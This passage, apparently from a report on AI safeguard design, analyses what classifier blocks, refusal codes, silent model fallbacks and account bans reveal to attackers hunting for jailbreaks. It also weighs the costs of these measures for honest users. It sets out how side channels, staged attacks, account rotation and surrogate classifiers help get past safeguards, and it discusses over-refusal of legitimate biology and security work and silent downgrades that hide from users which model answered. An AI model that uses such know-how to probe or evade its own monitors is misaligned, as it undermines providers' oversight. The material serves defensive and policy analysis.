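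| Service | How a block appears | Harm category | Severity | Stage responsible | Text sent before the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude API | A successful response with the stop code "refusal" | One of five, or blank | Not given | Partly visible, since the reply is either empty or cut short | Sometimes. Developers should discard it. |
| OpenAI's API | An error with the code "cyber_policy", or a delayed reply that never starts | The error code identifies cybersecurity | Not given | A delay suggests that an extra check is running | Possible before a cybersecurity error, none after a failed extra check |
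| Google's Gemini API | A block reason for a request, a stop code for a reply | Yes | Four bands of probability, from negligible to high | Yes | Yes, if the reply was streaming |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | An error for a request, a stop code for a reply | Yes | Four bands, from safe to high | Yes | Yes, if the reply was streaming |

Google's and Microsoft's filters reveal the most. They mainly cover hate, sexual content, violence and similar subjects, and they can return ratings even for exchanges they allow. A developer can see an edit move a request from "high" to "medium", so the ratings give coarse access to the classifier's score. Anthropic and OpenAI give no such rating for the classifiers that guard against biological and cyber misuse.

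Anthropic's five categories are cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. The category can also be blank, which makes six possible values, so an attacker learns at most 2.6 bits from it per block. The category usually adds very little, because an attacker who asks only about biology will get "bio" nearly every time. An attacker learns more from an unexpected category. If a biology request is labelled as an attempt to extract reasoning, the attacker learns that the subject didn't trigger the block.

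The one-sentence explanation adds even less. In Anthropic's documented example, it only restates the category, and Anthropic warns developers that the wording may change.

### What has changed since Claude Opus 4

McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a query. GPT-5's API didn't disclose this, but an attacker could infer it from side channels over successive queries.

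According to the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier block came with the stop code and no further message. In the current version, the block also comes with the category and the explanation. The page now lists three kinds of refusal that a program can tell apart: a classifier block has the stop code, a failed input or copyright check returns an error, and a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text.

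Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* contradicts part of this, saying that model refusals and classifier blocks both carry the stop code. In that case the category distinguishes them, and a blank category is ambiguous. Either way, an attacker can usually still tell a model refusal from a classifier block, and a staged attack relies on that distinction. It is harder to tell whether the request or the reply caused a block, because Anthropic's newer classifiers evaluate the two together.

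OpenAI now discloses some of what attackers once had to infer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes two ways customers can get the "cyber_policy" error. Organisations under a zero-data-retention agreement, which limits what OpenAI stores, can get it for a single suspicious request, even partway through a streamed reply. Other organisations get it when their suspicious traffic passes a threshold and OpenAI temporarily withdraws access to the model. The same error can therefore refer to one request or to recent traffic, depending on the organisation's agreement.

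For other requests the signal is a delay. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may hold back a streamed reply while it runs more checks, and that no text appears if the reply fails. In June 2026 OpenAI described how this looked in Codex, its coding tool. Users saw a message that the request needed additional safety checks, then either the reply or the notice "This content can't be shown".

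That gives an attacker three outcomes instead of two: no extra check, a check that the reply passed, and a check that it failed. A passed check is the useful outcome because it shows that the request is close to the boundary, much as a score would. Anthropic's two-stage system gives no sign when its stronger classifier clears an exchange.

OpenAI's design limits what attackers can learn from delays. After a run of risky requests, the company may check every request from the account, including those unrelated to biology or security. A delay then no longer shows whether the latest request seemed risky. An attacker can find out that every request is being checked only by sending a harmless one and seeing whether it is delayed too.

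### Public moderation endpoints

Some companies also offer a classifier as a product. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends its free Moderation API to developers who want to filter what their users send. The API returns a yes-or-no verdict and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure AI Content Safety, returns a severity level for each of its categories.

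A score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits, while a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one. McKenzie and colleagues point out that an endpoint attackers can query separately from the model also lets them work on one component of the defences in isolation.

The danger from a public surrogate depends on how closely it resembles the private classifier. OpenAI's endpoint has categories for violence, self-harm and illicit behaviour but none specifically for biological weapons or hacking. An attacker could tune a request until the endpoint scored it as harmless and still not know how the biology classifier would score it.

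These scores let honest developers see which category a message fell into, choose their own thresholds, and stop a user's message before it reaches the main model and counts against their organisation. A verdict without a score would still let them stop messages, but not choose thresholds. Providers can reduce the conflict between helping developers and informing attackers by keeping the public classifier clearly different from the one that guards dangerous capabilities, and developers lose nothing if they do.

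### Partial safe answers

According to OpenAI, safety training used to teach ChatGPT to either comply fully or refuse. This works well for plainly harmful requests but poorly for dual-use ones, where the same information serves innocent and malicious purposes. For example, a full answer to a question about setting off fireworks might help someone cause harm, but a refusal doesn't help someone whose display won't light. GPT-5 introduced "safe completions", which give as much help as the safety rules allow. The model might explain general principles but leave out exact quantities.

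A partial answer doesn't clearly show an attacker whether the attack worked. An attack program that looks for refusal phrases would count it as a success, and one that checks for real detail has to grade each reply, which is slow and error-prone. Grading was also the weakest part of Anthropic's first bounty programme, where the graders worked for the defender. But each attempt gives the attacker some text to build on.

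Which requests a model answers can also depend on the user. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker who probes from a flagged account therefore maps a stricter boundary than other accounts face. The query-counting theorems assume a fixed classifier, so they don't cover this case.

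A legitimate biologist whose account has been flagged has the same experience. A question that the service answers for a colleague fails for them, and rewording it may not help because the wording wasn't the cause.

### Handing the request to a less capable model

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* advised developers who often got refusals from two of its newer models to try the older Claude Sonnet 4. Providers have since automated this switch. When a classifier flags a request, the service sends it to a model that is less dangerous in that subject, and the user gets an answer instead of a block.

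| Product | Flagged subject | Model that answers | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | GPT-5.2 | At first, in most versions of the tool, only a model name in the logs. Later, a notice. |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex, June 2026 | Biology and cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Luna, if the user chooses it | A notice with an optional retry |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology | Claude Opus 5 | A notice and a label on the reply |
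| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 | A notice and a label on the reply |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 | A notice and a label on the reply |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology, development of leading AI models | Claude Opus 5 | A notice and a label on the reply |

Two support articles, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, describe Anthropic's rules for its apps. If users turn off model switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract the model's reasoning without falling back to another model. This protects the signal that helped attackers most in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment.

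Developers who use Anthropic's API have to ask for the fallback. The response then names the model that answered, marks the point where one model took over from another, and gives the category that caused the switch. After a fallback, the API can send later turns of the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those replies lack the marker because no model declined those turns, so a program has to check the model's name to detect that the weaker model answered.

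OpenAI was at first much less open about rerouting requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* stated that the company was sending suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, but only the newest test version of its command-line tool displayed a message about it. The company promised to add the message to its other tools within days. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes how a user noticed on 12 February 2026 that Codex had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and found GPT-5.2's name in the responses. The user later verified their identity with OpenAI, which was the official remedy, but reported that the switching came back.

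According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog (Vaughan, 2026), by April Codex showed a notice whenever it rerouted a request. It's less clear what happened after that. In June, OpenAI wrote that Codex would not silently switch models "through this control", meaning the optional retry, but this doesn't rule out silent switching by another mechanism. In July, Vaughan still described automatic downgrades to GPT-5.2.

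A similar dispute arose over ChatGPT in 2025, about a different kind of safeguard. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying users objected when the service moved emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more conservative model.

An attacker who gets a labelled fallback learns that the request was blocked and under which category, and also gets an answer that the provider considers safe enough to give. A silent fallback hides the verdict in principle, but the Hacker News author detected one from speed and feel before looking at any log. An attacker who expects a switch could test for it more systematically, for instance with questions that only the stronger model gets right, and would probably need only a few extra queries. Silent fallbacks do more harm to honest users, since most of them aren't checking and will blame the product, or trust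 a worse answer than the one they paid for.

### What stops cost honest users

False positives are rare as a share of all traffic, as providers usually say, but they are concentrated in a few professions. Anthropic's final 2026 classifier system refused 0.05% of queries in its trial on real traffic. If 1% of queries concerned biology and every refused query was among them, 5% of biology queries would be refused, and a biologist who sent 50 a day would have two or three refused.

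The companies concede that safeguards on their most capable models catch many legitimate requests. Anthropic calls the safeguards on Fable 5 intentionally broad. They catch a large fraction of dual-use biology questions, including ones about drug design and toxicology, so the company doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research. It also tells security workers to expect high fallback rates. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI warned that its monitoring might affect security professionals while it calibrated its classifiers.

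Anthropic's billing is indirect evidence of which subjects have the most false positives. Since at least September 2026, the company has charged for requests it blocks before any output only if they fall in subjects where it measures few false positives. Those subjects include biology but not cybersecurity.

Vaughan counted dozens of false-positive reports on the Codex project's GitHub page. These public complaints illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is, because nobody knows how many affected developers didn't file a report, or how many of those who did were doing something the classifier was right to flag.

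Opacity adds a second cost, because a user who doesn't know why a request failed can't fix it. Even a block with a category leaves most of the work undone:

- Anthropic's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including stored memories, search results and attached files. The text that caused the block may be something the user never typed or saw.
- The cause stays in the conversation. If a developer continues without removing or rewording the turn that triggered the block, Anthropic's API will keep refusing.
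- A block doesn't count as an error in Anthropic's API. Monitoring that tracks error rates will miss it, and a batch job lists the refused request among its successes.

These problems are worse in long automated tasks. If each step of a 100-step task has a 1% chance of a false block, only 37% of tasks will finish without one. After a block in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false block at step 10 can lower the quality of the remaining 90 steps.

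Under OpenAI's account-wide checks, a security engineer with enough flagged requests could find unrelated work slowed down too, and in the June design the slowdown could carry over from Codex to ChatGPT. OpenAI told these users that a notice didn't in itself mean they had broken its rules. A July version of OpenAI's article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer explains what triggers the account-wide checks. In it, OpenAI asks people who are repeatedly blocked by mistake to send support the exact message, the time and the request ID.

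When a service gives no notice, users can't tell a safety measure from a fault. In *Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user posted a debug panel showing that a request for a GPT-5.6 model had gone to GPT-5.5-mini. The user had already tried logging in again, clearing cookies and changing their network connection. The thread doesn't establish whether the cause was a classifier, a usage limit or a bug.

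### What outside testers can't tell

Researchers measuring a model's abilities have to decide how to interpret refused questions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes results on the company's TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures that scientists have used themselves. Astra scored 48.4% overall and 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment leaves out refused questions, the model declined about 24% of them, or roughly 37.

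Both figures are above OpenAI's 36.4% threshold, which is the 80th percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates, so the choice between them didn't affect the company's conclusion. A 15-point gap could easily change the conclusion in a closer case. A tester who mistook the refusals for wrong answers would underestimate a potentially dangerous ability, and the error would go unnoticed if the service disguised its blocks as confused or unhelpful replies from the model.

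OpenAI handles this by giving selected testers special access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran its capability tests on Astra with the production classifiers switched off and also had a version trained not to refuse. Testers without such an arrangement depend on what the service shows when it blocks a request. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, records classifier blocks from Claude with their category, so evaluators can count them separately from failures. Inspect can also turn on fallback models, but evaluators who use them have to check which model answered each question, or the score will mix two models' abilities.

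The same information would help the attacker in McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack, and any signal meant for testers has this problem. Providers can partly avoid it by giving details only to verified researchers, but then they decide who can check their claims.

### Whether the law requires reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts them because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. The duty covers removing or hiding content, stopping payments, and suspending the service or an account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and how to contest the decision.

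This probably doesn't cover an ordinary classifier block. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot that saves conversations arguably does this, but an API that keeps nothing hardly does. Even if the service is a host, a blocked reply is the provider's own output, not information the user provided. A blocked request is closer to being covered because it comes from the user, but the provider has declined to act on the message, which usually stays visible in the user's conversation.

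Suspensions fit the article much better, because it expressly covers ending or suspending a service "in whole or in part". If a chatbot counts as a host, a provider that withdraws a customer's access to one model for suspicious activity could plausibly have to give a statement of reasons. Publicly shared conversations and custom chatbots are also closer to the posts and pages the drafters had in mind.

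A service could comply without helping attackers much. The article requires reasons that are as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, and it doesn't mention scores or thresholds. Anthropic's category and explanation already provide part of what a statement would need, but not the facts the decision relied on.

Other European rules leave a similar gap. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. A single refused question is unlikely to qualify, though losing an account needed for work might. The EU's AI Act also includes a right to an explanation, but it covers decisions that organisations use high-risk systems to make about people, for example in hiring or credit. None of the three rules clearly gives someone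 a right to be told why a chatbot won't answer their question about virology.

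## Account bans and the cost of a flagged query

Losing an account is worse than losing an answer, for attackers and honest customers alike. When a provider only blocks harmful requests, an attacker who is blocked pays only for another attempt. If the provider also closes accounts after enough blocks, each blocked request brings the attacker closer to having to replace the account.

### A formula with two prices

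Researchers used to compare attacks on black-box classifiers by their total number of queries, as if every query cost the same. In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a different measure:

cost = Q_total · c0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries and Q_flagged is the number that the classifier labels as bad. Every query has a small cost c0, such as a fee or bandwidth. A flagged query adds a much larger cost c_flagged, because it brings the account closer to suspension. Flagging depends only on the classifier's verdict, so a photo of a puppy that the classifier mistakes for pornography counts as flagged, and a pornographic image that it misses doesn't.

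By this measure the existing attacks did badly. A standard image classifier flagged 50% to 84% of their queries, depending on the attack. The attacks were designed to use few queries, and the quickest way to locate a boundary is to test points on both sides of it.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to approach the boundary from the allowed side, which takes many more queries but triggers fewer flags. The search with 1,024 positions had the same tradeoff, since an attacker who could risk only one blocked query needed up to 1,023 queries instead of 10.

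| Attack | Flags, original | Flags, redesigned | Increase in unflagged queries | Flag-to-query cost ratio at which the redesign pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,975 | 686 | 352 times | About 390 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | About 610 | 1,419 times | About 3,300 |
| RayS | 244 | About 103 | 3.4 times | Below 1 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's query counts. For RayS, the redesign is cheaper at almost any cost per flag. For HopSkipJump, it is cheaper only if a flag costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. The redesigned OPT easily beats the original OPT, but it beats the original HopSkipJump only if a flag costs at least about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary query.

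Debenedetti and colleagues used the rules of social media companies to estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker in practice than an ordinary one. Facebook let users upload 1,000 photos to an album, but stopped them from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. So it is unclear whether the redesigned HopSkipJump is worth using.

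Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the ordinary RayS attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the redesigned version needed 311, with 79 flagged. At seven violations per account, the ordinary attack would take 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. Only an attacker in a hurry would need that many. Facebook's seventh violation led only to a one-day restriction, so a patient attacker could have waited and reused the same accounts.

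### Information per flag

The penalty for flags also changes which queries are worth sending. If a classifier blocks a share p of an attacker's queries, each answer carries at most h(p) bits on average, where h is the binary entropy function, so the attacker learns at most h(p)/p bits per flag. That limit is about 8 bits at a block rate of 1%, 2 bits at 50%, and 0.08 bits at 99%.

In the earlier example with 2^40 possibilities, the attacker needed 35 bits, which takes at least about 430 queries at a block rate of either 99% or 1%. Nearly all of those queries are flagged at the 99% rate, but only about four are at 1%. A provider that bans by counting flags therefore puts much more pressure on an attacker whose requests nearly all fail than on one who can keep most requests on the allowed side. Doing that may be difficult with text, because the attacker has to find allowed requests that still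 reveal something about the forbidden ones.

### What bans would add to a $330 attack

UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330, on accounts exempt from bans. The formula gives a rough idea of the cost without that exemption. Suppose that:

- the classifier flags half of the queries, a share at the low end of the image attacks
- the provider closes each account at its twentieth flag
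- a replacement account costs $10.

The search then draws 330,000 flags and uses up 16,500 accounts, which cost $165,000, or 500 times as much as the queries. Each flag costs $0.50, which is 1,000 times the $0.0005 cost of a query and matches the lower end of the estimate for social media.

The total depends heavily on the provider's threshold and the price of an account, neither of which is public.

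| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed | At $1 each | At $10 each | At $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110,000 | $110,000 | $1.1 million | $11 million |
| 20 | 16,500 | $16,500 | $165,000 | $1.65 million |
| 100 | 3,300 | $3,300 | $33,000 | $330,000 |
| 1,000 | 330 | $330 | $3,300 | $33,000 |

If the threshold is lenient and accounts are cheap, bans cost the attacker no more than the queries do, but a strict threshold and expensive accounts make the attack too expensive for almost anyone except a government.

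An attacker facing these prices would also try to draw fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a compromise version of OPT that drew 4.1 times fewer flags but made 4.6 times more unflagged queries. The same trade against a text classifier would cut the account bill, at $10 per account, from $165,000 to about $40,000, and raise the query bill only to about $800. The most extreme version would cost more in total than the compromise, because its extra queries alone would come to about $58,000. The trade may be harder to make with text, which can't be changed in such small steps.

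The $165,000 is also a one-off cost. Once the attacker has found a universal jailbreak, using it should draw few flags, and the attacker can share or sell it until the provider fixes the weakness.

Bans are a much smaller obstacle to skilled people than to automated search. The testers who found four universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's older design took 27 hours on average, or some 2,200 chats at the public demonstration's pace of about 81 an hour. If the classifier flagged half of those chats, and an account still cost $10 and was banned after twenty flags, the tester would lose 55 accounts, worth $550. Opening 55 accounts would be a nuisance, particularly if each required an identity check, but the money wouldn't stop a serious attacker.

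### Flags on honest users

A strict threshold catches more honest users. Anthropic's final 2026 system refused 0.05% of real traffic. If a user sends 1,000 queries a month and each has a 0.05% chance of a flag, independently of the others, the user averages half a flag a month. The chance of three or more is

1 − e^−0.5 · (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 1.4%

A provider that closed accounts at three flags a month would close about one in 70 honest accounts each month, or about 16% over a year. If the count never reset, about 94% of honest users would reach three flags within the year. A threshold of 20 would close practically no honest accounts, even if the count ran all year.

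But flags aren't independent, because they depend heavily on what the user works on. Suppose one user in a hundred is a biologist who asks only about biology, and these users draw all the flags. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but each biologist now gets about 50 flags a month and everyone else gets none. A threshold of three flags a month then catches 1% of users instead of 1.4%, but that 1% is made up of all the biologists. Raising the threshold to 20 doesn't help, because nearly every biologist exceeds that too.

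Flags also cluster in time, because the text that caused one stays in the conversation and an automated agent may resend a blocked request several times before its owner notices. In its help article on additional safety checks, OpenAI suggests that users retry permitted requests with a narrower scope. That is sensible after a single block, but if the retries count toward a threshold, an honest user who follows the advice looks more like an attacker.

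It also matters which flags count toward a ban. The probe that screens traffic in Anthropic's system flagged about 5.5% of it, so someone who sends 1,000 queries a month would get about 55 flags. A provider that counted those flags toward a threshold of 20 would ban nearly all of its regular users.

A rule based on the share of queries flagged, instead of the number, would be fairer to heavy users. In these examples, the attacker has half of all queries flagged, the biologist 5%, and the average user 0.05%. But an attacker can lower the share by adding harmless traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes something similar, where the operators of one account network mixed forbidden use of Claude with unrelated customers' requests.

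### What providers say they do

OpenAI publishes more of its procedure than most companies. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and if an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. This gives a company time to deal with one misbehaving customer. It would also give an attacker time to run many queries in an automated search, but OpenAI also reserves the right to block accounts.

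Most organisations that use the API serve many people, and a ban on the whole organisation cuts all of them off. OpenAI therefore asks developers to send a safety identifier with each request, a stable code for each end user that contains no personal information. OpenAI says this makes one person's misuse less likely to disrupt everyone else. For cybersecurity requests, OpenAI can suspend a single identifier after human review and warnings, but without identifiers it may suspend the entire organisation. Customers who think a suspension is wrong can ask support to lift it before the seven days are up.

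The identifiers are optional, and how well they work depends on the developer. A blocked user who opens a new account with the developer gets a new identifier, so OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from doing this. OpenAI also says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier after a high-confidence violation, even if the block was a mistake.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, sign-ups from unsupported countries and breaches of the terms of service among the reasons for a ban. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. It warns API customers based on thresholds for violations across the whole account. Banned users can log in to file an appeal, and members of a suspended organisation can request a review.

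Anthropic's account bans have risen sharply since 2024. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026). In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

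In the same six months of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversal rate was 10.6%, up from about 4% in late 2024, when the company received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. The rise could mean that a larger share of the bans were mistakes, or that the company reviews appeals more generously.

Neither rate shows how often Anthropic bans honest people. The reversals are 0.4% of all bans, probably too low as an error rate because some people who are banned unfairly won't appeal. The 10.6% is probably too high, because an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than someone who registered thousands of accounts in bulk. The totals also include bans for every reason, so they don't show how many resulted from classifier flags.

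Some bans follow an investigation rather than the crossing of a set threshold. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI closed after linking them to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations, one of which aimed to smear Japan's prime minister. Much of the harm in these cases comes from what the person does with the text, which a classifier that judges one message at a time can easily miss.

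### Identity checks and tiers

If accounts are the attacker's main cost, a provider can raise that cost by making accounts harder to get. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for a few uses. An individual has to show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. An organisation also has to give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's partner Persona collects and holds the images. An account that passes the check can still be banned later.

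A check like this can limit the number of accounts an attacker opens as well as raise their price, because a person's face and documents are harder to replace than an email address. If the provider refuses new accounts to people it has already banned, every ban uses up an identity, and an attacker who needs 16,500 accounts needs roughly 16,500 people.

Tiered access instead uses identity to give trusted users more freedom. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began with automated identity checks that reduced friction for security workers, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. Its current programme has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI says that approval for Blue covers only a particular person or service, organisation, project and model, and that Red requires separate approval. Customers of its most restricted cyber model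 must also list the network addresses they will use, which should make a stolen key much less useful from any other address.

Tiers are the most promising answer to the biologist problem, because a provider can give verified specialists a higher threshold and keep a strict one for everyone else. But specialists have to hand over personal documents and wait for approval, and some, such as students or independent researchers, may not have an institution to vouch for them. Tiers also make verified accounts more valuable to steal or buy. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited the sign-up routes for education, security research and start-ups, and has tightened verification for all of them.

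### Where accounts come from in bulk

Organised groups have run more accounts than the 16,500 in the worked example. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They collected its answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. One commercial proxy network managed over 20,000 accounts at the same time and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

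Unlike a search for a jailbreak, that campaign used prompts that looked ordinary one by one. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so the accounts may have lasted much longer than ones flagged on every second query. The campaign shows that somebody can assemble enough accounts, but it is little evidence of how fast they could replace them at the rate a flagged search would need.

Accounts also appear to be cheap. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, the journalist Francis Cheng interviewed people who open accounts, buy subscriptions and complete identity checks for brokers. One woman earned about $1 for an account. A student who recruited others said each finished job paid about $3, which she split with the recruit. The brokers also supplied the payment cards, so an account costs them more than the worker's fee.

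Identity checks did stop some of this work. Cheng reports that a face check came up on some devices and that failing it ended the job. Recruiting people also takes time. The student had recruited about 20, and at that rate an attacker would need more than 800 recruiters like her to collect 16,500 accounts. But if checks raise the price of an account only from about $1 to a few dollars, a provider can't reach most of the values in the table's right-hand column.

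DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that some resellers get round tighter controls by founding shell companies outside China, including in the United States, and using them to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. The claim is third-hand, since DT Next, an Indian outlet, was summarising a South Korean newspaper that relied partly on The Information.

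Many attackers wouldn't need accounts of their own, because resellers rent out shared ones. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service with 881 users that charged 5% to 15% of the official price. It pooled accounts opened to collect free cloud credits, such as a $100 bonus from Amazon. An account with $100 of credit can be worth more to a fraudster than it costs to open, and the table doesn't cover that case.

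The largest operation on record involves servers called transfer stations, which relay requests from users in China to American models. The count in Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) comes from the security company Team Cymru. The provider sees only the relay, so it can't tell which user sent a harmful request. If it closes the account, everyone using it loses access for a while, and the person who sent the request loses no more than the others. Account sellers connected to the trade exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen credentials, in which case the ban affects the victim of the theft.

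Resellers do have a reason to police their customers, because they lose money whenever a customer's requests get an account closed. A customer who draws a flag on every second query would be very expensive to serve. One of the two programs behind most of the relays includes a feature for auditing prompts, which an operator could use to find and remove such a customer. If a reseller charged for the lost accounts instead, the attacker would pay the costs shown in the table.

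The defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tracks each user over time. The paper concedes that a determined attacker could avoid it by moving between accounts, but argues that opening and rotating accounts creates unusual patterns. It cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, even though each request had looked plausible on its own.

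*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and pool the answers from several identities. If the service can't see who is pooling answers, and attackers can retry and learn from feedback, even an ideal defender can't keep both successful attacks and wrongful refusals low. The paper's results on 91 test tasks support this. It proposes either finding an independent way to link the identities or making identities and retries expensive. Bans and identity checks try to do the second.

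### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

A zero-data-retention agreement limits a provider's ability to investigate flagged queries more than its ability to count them. OpenAI can still restrict a customer with such an agreement once the customer's suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold. It could do that by keeping a running total without storing any text. But a reviewer who gets an appeal may have no text to read, so mistakes are harder to correct.

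In Team Cymru's relay study, seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back. According to Help Net Security, this could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't see the prompts, so they couldn't confirm what kind of abuse it was, if any.

### Bans don't require a hidden classifier

To ban an attacker, a provider needs a record that an exchange looked harmful and a way to link that record to an account. It can have both and still tell the user why the request failed. When a model refuses and explains its reasons, the provider can add the exchange to the account's count of flagged queries, just as it would after an unexplained block.

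Providers could catch attackers sooner by counting model refusals as well as classifier blocks. In Zhang and colleagues' test of a guarded service, the model refused more of the disguised requests than the classifier blocked. Counting both would have more than doubled the flags recorded and the accounts the attacker lost.

Refusals are a noisier signal than classifier flags because models decline plenty of harmless requests. Counting every refusal would put more honest users over a given ban threshold. The threshold would then have to rise, which would remove some of the benefit of counting refusals. A provider could instead run a classifier over the refused exchanges afterwards and count only those flagged as harmful. This classifier would block nothing, and users would never encounter it.

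Some of the largest bans didn't depend on harmful-looking requests. Individual prompts in the distillation campaigns could look like ordinary data analysis, but Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and noticed accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

Bans do depend on secrecy in one respect, because they deter only attackers who have to make their failed attempts on the provider's own service. If the classifier's weights were public, or if the attacker had an accurate surrogate, those attempts could all happen offline, and the attacker would arrive with a finished jailbreak and a clean account. Debenedetti and colleagues note that transferred attacks draw no flags during the search, though they succeed less often. They add that training a surrogate on the target's own verdicts requires sending the target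 many queries that it will flag. Bans therefore depend on keeping the weights private, which helps providers that rely on model refusals as much as those that use a classifier.

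## Defences that hide, blur or watch the feedback

Bans increase the penalty for each failed attempt. Providers can also make each attempt less informative, or look for signs of a long search across many accounts. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the main test of any of these defences is whether it still works once attackers know that a provider uses it.

### Making every refusal look the same

To keep attackers from learning which layer stopped them, McKenzie and colleagues suggest prompting the generating model to write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request, and running flagged requests through the remaining stages anyway.

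Anthropic's final 2026 system refused 0.05% of queries in ordinary traffic, so generating unseen replies to the refused queries would add about 0.05% to the cost of running the model. An attacker could raise that cost. If the classifier blocked half of the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's search, and each unseen reply cost the provider one cent, the replies would cost $3,300, ten times what the institute paid for the queries. Bans would normally end such a search much sooner.

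Hiding the work of a two-stage classifier requires more computing or slower replies. Anthropic's first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and that second check could show up as a small delay even when the exchange is allowed. Running the stronger classifier on all traffic would equalise the timing, but it would run about 18 times as often. A fixed pause on every reply would need no extra computing but would make every user wait.

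Hiding output blocks also makes users wait. If a block arrives when a user has read half an answer, the user can tell that the output classifier caused it. To conceal that, the provider has to hold back each reply until the classifier has checked all of it. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait 20 seconds before seeing any of a 1,000-token reply.

Knowing that a system uses uniform refusals doesn't help an attacker much, because several causes still produce the same response. The refusals may still differ in consistency, since a model that picks its words at random can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, while a classifier usually gives the same text the same verdict. Uniform refusals also don't stop attacks that never relied on knowing what caused a refusal. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack succeeded on 33% of harmful requests and sent the finished system only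 40 queries per request, so they expect monitoring to be less likely to catch it. They also expect it to fail against a classifier that reads the reply as it streams. A provider can combine such a classifier with uniform refusals if the classifier reads the reply in order while the user waits.

According to Vaughan, OpenAI could respond to repeated flags on a Codex account by rerouting all of that account's requests to the weaker model until the user resolved the flags through the Trusted Access programme or the measure expired. Like OpenAI's account-wide checks, this hides which request seemed risky, but an honest developer whose account is flagged loses the stronger model for all work.

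### Random decisions

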